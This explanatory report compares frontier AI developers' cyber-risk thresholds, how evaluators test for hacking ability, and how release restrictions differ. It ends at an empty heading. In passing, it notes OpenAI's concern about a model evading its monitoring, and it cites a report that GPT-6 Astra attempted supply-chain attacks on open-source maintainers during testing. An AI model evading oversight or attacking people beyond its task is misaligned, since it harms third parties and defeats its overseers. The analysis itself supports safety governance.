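# How comparable are AI developers' cyber-risk thresholds and release restrictions?

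## What is a cyber-capability threshold, and what would make two of them comparable?

A cyber-capability threshold, or cyber threshold, is a level of hacking ability that an AI developer sets in advance, with a promise to act if one of its models reaches it. The developer may promise to test the model further, protect it better or limit who can use it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish these thresholds in policy documents generally called safety frameworks, and each company wrote its own.

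Two decisions from 2026 show why that matters. On 7 April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations and some 40 others that maintain critical software, and had no plan to make it generally available. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Both companies believed their model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software with little or no human help. The decisions alone don't show which company was stricter or which model was more dangerous.

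### The if-then structure

A safety framework is based on a conditional promise. If a model passes a certain level of ability, the company should bring in stricter safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described the principle behind the original version as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Safeguards reduce misuse or theft of the model, and include refusals, filters, monitoring and protection of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A company can make this promise before the danger exists, and doesn't need to put the safeguards in place until it does.

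Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a field such as cybersecurity only if it sees a plausible route to severe harm there, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then sets a "High" threshold for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger of that size and a "Critical" threshold for abilities that create a danger with no ready precedent. Before a release, staff run automated tests with warning scores chosen in advance, and they can add slower work, such as probing by human experts, where the scores leave doubt. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and decides whether to treat the threshold as crossed. If it does, the company needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. OpenAI's leadership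 makes the final decision.

Crossing a capability threshold therefore doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A model crosses an "enabling capability threshold" when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released it with no extra safeguards. It meets an acceptable deployment threshold when the developer considers the risk that remains with safeguards in place low enough for release. In the same week, OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the first threshold and, with safeguards, met the second.

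### The vocabulary of an attack

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records behind a web server whose software has a bug that lets in anyone who sends a very long password. The bug is a zero-day if the people who could fix the software do not know about it. The few lines of code that send the long password to get in are an exploit. The exploit gives an intruder a foothold on one machine, but not yet access to the records. An end-to-end attack goes through every stage, from picking the hospital and finding the server to reaching the records, copying them and demanding a ransom.

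Now suppose the hospital installs software fixes promptly, asks for a second proof of identity at every login and watches its network for odd behaviour. It has become a hardened target, and the intruder will probably need to chain together exploits for several flaws. Uplift is how much an AI model adds to what that intruder could do with other available tools. If the model lets the intruder get in after an afternoon instead of a month with a search engine and free hacking software, it has provided some uplift. It has provided much more if the intruder could never have got in without it.

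Two models from 2026 provide real examples of exploit chains. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, and chained them together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Astra built a chain against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web file, the exploit broke out of the sandbox, which is supposed to contain such files, and ran commands on the computer itself. Both chains are impressive, but neither is an end-to-end attack, because the models did not have to choose a victim, stay hidden on a live network or steal data.

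### Why hacking ability is hard to bound

Cyber capabilities pose a dual-use problem because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. A thief targeting a hospital and the hospital's own security engineer both search the code for a flaw, and both may write an exploit, the thief to get in and the engineer to convince the software's maker that the flaw is real. What they do differs only after the exploit works. If a developer removes a model's ability to find zero-days, the engineer loses it too, and the hospital stays vulnerable to anyone who finds the flaw by other means. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and so weaken national security. Developers have concluded that it matters who is asking, so they have set up "trusted access" programmes, which give vetted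 users cyber capabilities that the general public does not get. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a limited time to equip defenders before strong offensive capabilities become widely available.

Biological knowledge is dual-use too, because what helps a chemist design a drug may help someone else design a toxin. But a person with perfect instructions for a biological weapon must still acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think these steps remain serious obstacles for novices. An exploit is text, so it needs no laboratory and is easy to copy, and the model that wrote it may be able to run it.

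The baseline for a cyber threshold also changes as software is patched. In biology, OpenAI can tie its High threshold to known threats and to a novice with basic training, and a known pathogen will still be a pathogen next year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that in cybersecurity new vulnerabilities continually emerge while defenders patch old ones, and that an advanced ability today may become commonplace defensive practice. An exploit that works on thousands of servers in March may work on only a handful in June. OpenAI's High threshold covers, among other things, the automated discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and which vulnerabilities qualify changes with every round of updates. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, and as software makers fix them, a later model has to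 be better at hacking to fit the same description.

### What a threshold can be made of

The Forum's report distinguishes thresholds by what they measure, and each kind has a drawback. A compute threshold measures the computing power used to train a model. It is by far the easiest to check, but more computing power does not always make a model more dangerous, and a small model trained specifically for hacking could fall below the threshold. A risk threshold measures the chance of harm itself, which is what people care about. It might, to use an invented figure, rule out any model that adds more than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack costing a billion dollars, but nobody can estimate such a chance reliably.

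Most frameworks use capability thresholds for cyber risk. These describe something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting zero-days without human help. Developers can test for such capabilities before release, which makes capability thresholds more practical than risk thresholds. They are also more closely tied to the danger than thresholds based on computing power. But success in a test is not the same as damage in the world, and evaluators have trouble choosing the tests that best track that damage.

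An outcome threshold is meant to close the gap by starting from the damage. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines its thresholds by the uplift a model provides towards a threat scenario. One of Meta's scenarios, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum in January 2026, is the automated end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network with best-practice protection. Such a threshold is clearly linked to real harm, but testing it requires building a realistic version of the scenario and judging how far the model got, which is hard to do well.

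Developers can combine these. The Forum suggests using compute to select models for closer study, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its capabilities have materially changed. The labels are also loose. The Forum classifies Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold, although its wording depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which describes risk.

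### Three tests of comparability

For two cyber thresholds to be comparable they should pass three tests: the same definition, the same measurement and the same consequence.

Two thresholds can use the same words and still differ. Many frameworks refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about how much that is. It also finds limited agreement on what counts as best practice in security, and so on what a hardened target is. Developers also measure uplift from different baselines. The Forum found that in 2025 Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed baseline from 2023, while Microsoft assessed marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by available tools. Those tools include open-weight models, which anyone can download and their developers can no longer control.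 Under Microsoft's approach, a model might cross the threshold while an identical one released later does not, because a rival released something similar in between. This approach can also lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which a series of models each add too little risk to count while the total keeps rising. A fixed baseline avoids that, but it can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed.

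Two thresholds use the same measurement if both companies' tests would give the same model the same verdict. Much depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, attempts and computing time that testers give a model to bring out its full ability. Developers have no standard for elicitation, which the Frontier Model Forum says makes their results difficult to compare. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside testers with better supporting software drew greater cyber capabilities from some models than the tests before release had shown.

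Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both say that a model reaches the threshold when it can carry out an end-to-end attack on a hardened target without human help. Both test this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which attacks do no damage, and both set the threshold at success on half of the targets. They test the same model, which has a 5 per cent chance of success in any single attempt. Alder allows one attempt per target, so the model breaks into about 5 per cent of them. Birch allows 50 attempts per target. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Alder therefore reports that the model is far below the threshold, while Birch reports that it is far above, even though they define the threshold in the same way.

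Suppose Alder adopts Birch's procedure and reaches the same verdict. Alder's framework calls for release to vetted partners only, while Birch's allows a public release with filters and monitoring. Both companies can truthfully announce that their model has crossed the cyber threshold, but the hospital still does not know who can use either model to attack its server. Matching restrictions can also mislead, because they may address different risks. Alder and Birch might both limit a model to vetted users, Alder because its model finds zero-days and Birch because its model could run large-scale fraud, an outcome on Meta's list.

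The April and September 2026 decisions had visibly different consequences, but that is not enough to call Anthropic the more cautious company. The difference could come from what each developer looked for or how thoroughly it looked. Anthropic's April announcement also gave the model's observed abilities as the reason for the restriction and cited no threshold.

### What "voluntary" means

Under a voluntary framework, the developer writes the threshold, judges whether its model has reached it, and may revise it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define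 tiers of risk. Neither text specifies how capable of hacking a model must be before its developer has to act.

Each developer also judges whether its own model has reached a threshold, even though it wants to sell that model. OpenAI says that its decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as test scores, so an outsider could not work out the decision from the scores alone. Some judgment is needed when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its own preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because some models had clearly come close to a threshold but the tests could not show whether they had passed it. Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution.

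Developers revise their frameworks, so a comparison between two companies holds only for the versions in force on a given day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself a "living document", and its change log lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The February version separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Meta undertakes to review its framework at least once a year. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, around the time the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Revisions do not necessarily weaken a policy, since Anthropic wrote its first one when language models did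 little more than chat. And when OpenAI gave its verdict on Astra two weeks after the Axios report, it quoted the Critical threshold in almost the same words as in April 2025.

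## How does each developer word its threshold?

The Frontier Model Forum gathered its six member companies' cyber thresholds in January 2026 and published them side by side the following month. It saw an "emerging consensus" around two dangers: a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that conducts a whole attack by itself. But the wordings differ more than that suggests. Microsoft mainly describes the attacker, Meta mainly describes the target, and Google DeepMind describes only the harm.

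The wordings also come from policies of different ages. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying its Critical threshold in September 2026. The wordings for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are as of January 2026. The Forum took Meta's wording from the company's Frontier AI Framework, not its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. For Anthropic, the Forum quoted version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced. Anthropic's cyber levels are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and their wording appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview.

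| Developer | Level | What the model does | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Single level | Gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift", beyond other public research or tools, in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | January 2026 |
| Anthropic, scaling policy 2.2 | Single level | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploit chains or writing complex malware | May 2025, since replaced |
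| Anthropic, scaling policy 3.4 | None | No cyber threshold | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | Tier 1 | Gives meaningful technical help with operations that use known techniques, but still needs human input to complete large-scale ones | September 2026 |
| | Tier 2 | Conducts operations completely and autonomously, develops novel offensive capabilities and persists adaptively | September 2026 |
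| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | January 2026 |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automates the end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network with best-practice protection, such as full patching and multi-factor login | January 2026 |
| | Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | January 2026 |
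| | Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through long-form fraud and scams at scale | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Low | Gathers public information, but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack | January 2026 |
| | Medium | Helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing, spoofing or social engineering by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets | January 2026 |
| | High | Gives a person of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day chains | January 2026 |
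| | Critical | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to use novel, effective strategies against hardened targets | January 2026 |
| OpenAI | High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up operations, including by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | April 2025 |
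| | Critical | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | April 2025 |

The Forum's list covers only its members, so any consensus the Forum found extends to at most half of the twelve developers with published frameworks in METR's survey. The non-members in the survey include xAI, NVIDIA and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi.

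### Anthropic's two documents

Eleven days after the Forum published its report on 13 February 2026, Anthropic introduced what it called a comprehensive rewrite of its scaling policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with new kinds, AI systems in positions of trust that could commit sabotage, and the automation of research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic's recommendations to the rest of the industry follow the same four headings, so they include no advice on how good at hacking a model must be before it needs stronger protection.

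Anthropic's policy would not require an outside review solely because a model became much better at hacking. The company promises a review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one on other grounds.

Anthropic's general reason for this narrow scope is that it wants the policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It uses "catastrophic" to mean harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Where the law requires more, Anthropic writes separate documents.

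Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and also uses it for the European Union's Code of Practice. The framework covers cyber offence as well as weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anyone who read only Anthropic's scaling policy would wrongly conclude that the company has no cyber threshold. Since Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, the framework's tiers may bind Anthropic more tightly than a cyber threshold in its voluntary scaling policy would.

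The division lasted into the autumn. On 9 November, Anthropic announced its next models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed their system card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which again covers cyber in its own section, apart from the evaluations under the scaling policy.

### Why "or" and "and" matter

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower of its two cyber tiers, but noted that the model was getting closer to Tier 2. On the same day, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the higher of its two levels. As the thresholds are worded, a model can reach OpenAI's top level with fewer abilities than it needs for Anthropic's, so the ratings don't show that Astra was better at hacking.

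A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems or run a novel operation from beginning to end. To reach Anthropic's Tier 2, a model must conduct operations completely and autonomously, develop novel offensive capabilities, and persist adaptively, which presumably means keeping its hold on a network as defenders respond. A model that writes excellent exploits for browsers and operating systems but gets lost inside a company's network could therefore be Critical under OpenAI's wording and Tier 1 under Anthropic's.

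The two companies also seem to use "novel" differently. OpenAI explains its Critical threshold by saying that novel operations pose the most serious threat, and it gives operations with new zero-days as an example. Under that reading, a previously unknown flaw makes an attack novel. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", although it called the model's cyber abilities the strongest of any it had released. But Mythos Preview had already found unknown flaws and chained them together in April, so Anthropic must mean more by "novel" than a flaw nobody knew about. Perhaps it means a new method of attack, but the wording of the tier doesn't specify.

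### Who the attacker is

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers generally set thresholds through threat modelling. They begin with the worst outcomes, sometimes guided by past disasters such as NotPetya, the malware that spread around the world in 2017. They then trace the steps an attacker would have to complete and look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most attackers today. They consider a model dangerous if it removes that bottleneck. Much of the variation in thresholds may arise because the companies have different bottlenecks in mind.

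Microsoft and Amazon word their thresholds in terms of the attacker's skill. Microsoft sorts attackers into low-skilled, low-to-medium-skilled and expert, and its levels depend on which of them a model helps and what it helps them do. Amazon's threshold refers to someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. That person already knows roughly how an exploit works and can read the model's output critically, so a model could help them a great deal and still be nearly useless to a beginner. Microsoft's low-skilled attacker needs the model to do more of the work.

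OpenAI's High threshold doesn't mention skill. The bottleneck it addresses is labour. A ransomware gang with five competent operators, each able to manage two break-ins a month, can attack ten organisations a month unless it hires more people. If a model takes over the routine work and each operator can supervise fifty break-ins a month, the gang can attack 250. The model would have removed a bottleneck to scaling, even though nobody in the gang has become more skilled and none of the attacks is new. OpenAI gives this kind of growth in the volume of existing attacks as the reason for its High level, because it might upset the balance between attack and defence. Microsoft's High level fits this case less well, since it covers help to people of low to medium skill and these operators may be more skilled than that.

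OpenAI names an attacker, the "novice", in its High threshold for biology, so it could have used similar language for hacking but chose different wording.

The Forum observes that frameworks generally don't discuss groups with high skill and large resources, although such groups may be able to do the greatest harm. One reason is that these groups may gain less from a model in the short run. The second half of Microsoft's Critical threshold, which covers well-resourced experts and hardened targets, is an exception. The Forum also leaves open how to add up small amounts of help across many attackers. A model might make one gang capable of a single enormous attack, or it might make 10,000 beginners slightly more capable, until defenders can't keep up with them. Microsoft's wording refers to "a low-skilled actor" in the singular, and it isn't obvious how it would apply to many beginners at once.

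### How much help is enough

The developers use nearly interchangeable words for the size of the uplift. Amazon uses "material", Microsoft "meaningful" and Google DeepMind "sufficient", and Anthropic used "significantly" in its older policy. OpenAI avoids such a word by saying that the model "removes" bottlenecks, but this also requires a judgment. If a model cuts the work of a break-in from a week to an hour, somebody still has to decide whether it has removed the bottleneck or only narrowed it.

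The thresholds also differ in the baseline they use to measure a model's help. Amazon's counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". OpenAI's cyber thresholds contain no baseline, but its biological High threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also refers to 2021 in its test for deciding which fields to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.

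The choice of baseline can decide whether a model's gain is material. In an invented example, a moderately skilled person needed 100 hours to find and exploit a certain kind of flaw in 2021. The same task takes 20 hours with models that anyone can download today and 10 hours with a new model from Alder. Alder's model makes the attacker ten times as fast as in 2021, but only twice as fast as with models that are already public. An evaluator could reasonably consider the tenfold gain material but not the twofold gain, and under Amazon's wording only the twofold gain counts.

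The Forum's own description of the consensus adds another baseline, which is the expertise, resources or time that an attack has "traditionally required". Read literally, that phrase would fix the baseline at some point before AI, which is close to OpenAI's approach in biology and far from Amazon's in cyber.

### How hard the target is

Half of the companies in the Forum's list indicate how well defended the target must be. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level to "hardened" ones, so much of the difference between the two levels depends on the word "reasonably". Microsoft also refers to hardened targets, but only in the part of its Critical level that concerns experts. Amazon and Google DeepMind don't specify any degree of protection, and neither do Anthropic's compliance tiers.

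Only Meta gives examples of a target's protections. Its example company has installed every software update and requires more than a password at login. These examples help, but they don't settle much. A hospital could have both protections but nobody watching its network at night, so an intruder who got in at midnight could go unnoticed until morning. Meta might count a successful attack on this hospital towards Cyber 1. OpenAI might count it towards High if the hospital is only reasonably hardened, or towards Critical if the hospital is hardened and the attack was novel.

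Both networks and software can be hardened, and the companies don't always mean the same one. A modern browser is hardened because its makers have built several barriers that an exploit must break through. A company could run that browser on a badly protected network, or run old, flawed software on a closely watched one. Meta covers networks in Cyber 1 and software in Cyber 2. OpenAI's Critical threshold uses hardened "systems" for zero-days and hardened "targets" for whole attacks, and both terms could refer to either software or networks.

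### How much the model does alone

Autonomy matters because it removes a limit on the number of attacks. The Forum points out that a human attacker has to sleep and can attack only a limited number of victims at once, whereas an autonomous system could work continuously on many. Its consensus is that a fully automated end-to-end attack is a critical leap.

Meta's and OpenAI's thresholds, and Anthropic's Tier 2, explicitly cover a model that carries out attacks without human involvement. Amazon's covers this only partly, since the model must help a person automate the development and exploitation of vulnerabilities but doesn't have to complete an attack. Microsoft's four levels all describe a model that assists somebody. Its January wording makes no separate provision for a model that attacks companies on its own, though such a model would no doubt worry Microsoft, and the company could argue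 that it gives a great deal of uplift to everyone who switches it on.

"Without human intervention" is hard to apply because human help varies in how much it contributes. A model might carry out twenty steps of an attack, stop, and continue only when someone types "keep going". This is human help, but it takes no skill and a short program could supply it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the test software sent the model an encouragement to continue whenever it gave up early. A person who supplies a stolen password contributes more than encouragement, and a person who chooses the victim and explains its network contributes more still. OpenAI sets its threshold at a "high level desired goal", which seems to allow a person to choose the victim but not to explain its network. Anthropic's Tier 1 covers models that depend on human input for large-scale operations, without distinguishing among these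 kinds of input.

### Zero-days

The Forum reports that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Its list supports this, since five of the six entries, all but Google DeepMind's, mention new or unknown flaws. But the companies place this ability at different levels. Microsoft gives new zero-day chains as an example of what makes a model High. OpenAI mentions zero-days only at Critical, which requires exploits of every severity, in many hardened systems, with no human help. A model that found a few zero-days in ordinary business software would satisfy Microsoft's example but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

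Microsoft's High and Critical levels also don't quite form a single scale. High refers to "novel zero-day exploit chains", while Critical refers only to "major vulnerabilities", which don't have to be new. A flaw can be major, publicly known and still unpatched on thousands of machines. On a literal reading, a model that explains to a beginner how to exploit such a flaw could reach Critical without having any of the abilities that Microsoft lists as examples of High. The qualification that the uplift must be "meaningful" probably prevents the strangest results, because free tools already help beginners exploit many known flaws.

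Meta is the only company in the Forum's list that includes the speed of defenders in its threshold. Its Cyber 2 outcome requires a model to exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them. Suppose a model needs two days to find a flaw and write a reliable exploit. If software makers take a month to find and fix the flaw, an attacker can use the exploit first, so the outcome is possible. If the makers have been running the same model on their code for weeks, they may have fixed the flaw already. The result therefore depends partly on who had access to the model first, and a developer could make the outcome less likely by giving defenders a long head start, without changing the model.

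### What harm must follow

Google DeepMind's threshold depends almost entirely on expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. To take invented figures, a model that is expert at attacking power grids might raise the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack from 1 to 2 per cent, which adds $500 million of expected harm a year. A model that writes convincing emails might add the same amount by leading to 500 more ransoms of $1 million each a year. The advantage of this threshold is that it covers dangers that take an unexpected form, but nobody can tell from a list of a model's abilities whether the model has crossed it.

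OpenAI considers severe harm at an earlier stage, when it chooses which fields to track. Its cyber thresholds describe abilities, so a model can reach High without OpenAI estimating how much damage it would do. In explaining the Critical level, the company says a model could harm military and industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. At High, it worries about a model that could act for long periods without direction and evade its monitoring, because OpenAI would then lose its ability to track every other risk. None of the other wordings in the Forum's list mentions possible harm to the developer.

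Microsoft's High threshold requires attacks that are "highly disruptive or destructive", but its Critical threshold has no such condition. Amazon mentions the value of the vulnerabilities but not harm. Meta's Cyber 3, which covers economic damage from fraud, has no counterpart elsewhere in the list. It would fit awkwardly into OpenAI's framework, which tracks only harms that are immediate or can't be remedied, because scam victims usually lose their money one at a time and banks can sometimes recover it.

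### One model under every wording

Applying the thresholds to one model makes their differences easier to see. Suppose Alder builds a model that lets a complete beginner find and exploit major flaws in common software. The beginner names a popular file-transfer program, and by evening the model has found an unknown flaw in it and written a working exploit. But the model can't complete an attack on a hardened network. After it gets onto one machine, the defenders detect its activity and remove it.

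This model appears to meet Microsoft's Critical threshold. It gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, which satisfies the first of the threshold's two alternatives. Its failure on the hardened network doesn't change this, because only the second alternative, about experts, mentions hardened targets.

Alder's model is High under OpenAI's thresholds because it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and a flaw in a popular program is surely "operationally relevant". It doesn't reach Critical through whole attacks, since it can't complete one against a hardened target. It also doesn't reach Critical through zero-days, as long as the common software it can break isn't hardened and critical. But browsers and operating systems are common software too, and OpenAI's evidence on Astra included an exploit chain against a hardened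 browser. If Alder's model could do the same to many such systems without help, it would be Critical even though it still couldn't complete an attack on the network.

Amazon would probably find that the model crosses its threshold. Its threshold describes a moderately skilled attacker rather than a beginner, but someone with some training can do whatever a beginner can do with the same model. The baseline makes this finding uncertain, because Alder's model may add nothing material if a downloadable model already finds flaws of this kind for anyone who asks.

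Under Meta's wording, the model does not meet Cyber 1, which requires the compromise of a well-protected company network, and Cyber 3 does not apply to it. It may well enable Cyber 2, if the flaws are critical, the software is well secured and the exploits work reliably before anyone fixes the flaws. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the expected harm, which would require more than the description of the model provides, including how many beginners might misuse it, what they would attack and how fast the makers of the software would respond.

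Whether Anthropic's thresholds cover the model depends on the document. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy doesn't cover it. The older policy, which the Forum quoted, included zero-day exploit chains among its examples and would probably have covered the model if the resulting attacks were sophisticated and destructive enough. The model can't be in Tier 2 of the compliance framework because it doesn't conduct complete operations. It doesn't seem to fit Tier 1 either, because it finds unknown flaws and Tier 1 describes help with known techniques. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5.1 suggests that the company puts such a model in Tier 1.

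So one model could be at the top of Microsoft's scale, one step from the top of OpenAI's and on the lower tier of Anthropic's. A different model would reverse some of these results, so they don't show that Microsoft has the strictest policy. Suppose Birch's model can't find new flaws but is very good at using stolen passwords and known weaknesses, and can take over a well-protected company network with no human help. It meets Meta's Cyber 1, which Alder's model would miss. At OpenAI it is at least High, and whether it is Critical depends on whether its strategy counts as novel. It doesn't cross Amazon's threshold, as Alder's model would, because Amazon's wording requires new vulnerabilities. It also falls short of Anthropic's Tier 2 because it lacks anything novel. Microsoft might rate it High because it helps people of low or medium skill, or Critical if the known weaknesses are major ones.

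### How far the consensus goes

No entry in the Forum's list explicitly contains both of the Forum's core thresholds, help for non-experts and autonomous end-to-end attacks, though the Forum says only that frameworks typically include "variations" on them. Microsoft is the only company to name a low-skilled attacker, and Amazon comes close by mentioning an undergraduate. Only Meta's and OpenAI's entries describe an automated attack from end to end. Anthropic's older phrase about enhancing or automating attacks could cover both thresholds, if enhancing an attack includes helping a beginner with it. OpenAI could likewise say that a model able to carry out a whole attack would help beginners most. These readings are reasonable, but the companies haven't written them down, and a developer under pressure to release a model could reasonably read its own text another way.

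The list is also weak evidence of consensus. According to a note beneath it, the Forum included only thresholds on which there was consensus, so companies may have others that differ more.

The Forum's suggestion that the industry should agree on what "significant" uplift means and what makes security "state of the art" weakens the claim further, since it would be unnecessary if the Forum's members already agreed. They have also yet to work out how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. In effect, the companies agree on which abilities to worry about but have no common view of what level of either ability is too high.

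METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a more definite wording. It is a template for developers, though METR doesn't put it forward as its ideal. In the August 2025 text, the cyber tier covers models that can carry out damaging attacks autonomously for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. By METR's test, a model reaches the tier if, with good elicitation, it solves half of the offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

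Under a rule like that, Alder and Birch would at least be arguing about the same thing. They would time experts on the challenges, run the model and count how many it solved. If the experts typically needed eight hours and the model solved six challenges out of ten, the model would have crossed the threshold. However, the result would measure performance on challenges rather than in real attacks. A model might solve eight-hour challenges and still fail against a hospital with a good security team. The rule also treats a flaw in a children's game the same as a flaw in a power station's control software. METR accepts these limits in exchange for something a tester can count, whereas Google DeepMind words its threshold in terms of harm, so deciding whether a model has reached it takes judgement.

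## How do developers judge that a model has reached a threshold?

A single test rarely settles whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so developers generally use more evidence than METR's example rule, which needs only a count of solved challenges. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several tests. Developers often test a model at three points: before it has any safeguards, to find the most it can do; after they add safeguards, to see how much the safeguards limit it; and shortly before release, because late training can change its abilities.

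### Five kinds of evidence

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a system that has a flaw. The model gets access to the system and some tools, and passes if it returns the string. For example, the flag might be in a file on a web server that only an administrator can read. The model would then have to find that the login page mishandles long passwords, write an exploit, gain administrator rights and open the file. Scoring is simple because the string is either right or wrong. But the model starts with the information that a flaw exists, which a real intruder lacks, and its training data may have included published solutions. A high score is evidence of separate skills, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, but not of the ability to carry out a whole attack.

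A cyber range tests whether a model can combine those skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a range called The Last Ones that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, nobody defends this network, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Ranges are the most direct test of thresholds about whole attacks, such as Meta's Cyber 1, but success on a weakly defended range is weak evidence that a model could take over a hardened target.

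Other benchmarks use flaws from real software. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run any code an attacker likes. The test gives the model the flaw. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, it also provides the patch, copies of the software before and after the repair, and debugging tools. ExploitBench therefore tests whether a model can exploit a flaw but not whether it can find one, and a zero-day threshold covers both.

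In expert red-teaming, security professionals try to get dangerous help from the model. They can change their approach as they learn what the model does well, and they can have it search current software for flaws and check whether any it finds are new. That makes red-teaming useful for a threshold like OpenAI's Critical, which concerns many real systems. But the result depends on who the experts are and how long they spend, so two companies' findings are hard to compare.

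Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly split people of similar skill into two groups, give one the model and the other a search engine or older tools, and compare their results. If 12 of 20 beginners break into a copy of the hospital's server with Alder's model, and 3 of 20 do so without it, the model has quadrupled their success rate. Microsoft's and Amazon's thresholds call for this kind of evidence. The result still depends on the baseline, which is the set of tools the second group may use. A trial also can't show whether a model can attack on its own, because it measures what people do with the model.

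None of these methods measures the expected harm that Google DeepMind's threshold refers to.

### Why scores do not carry over

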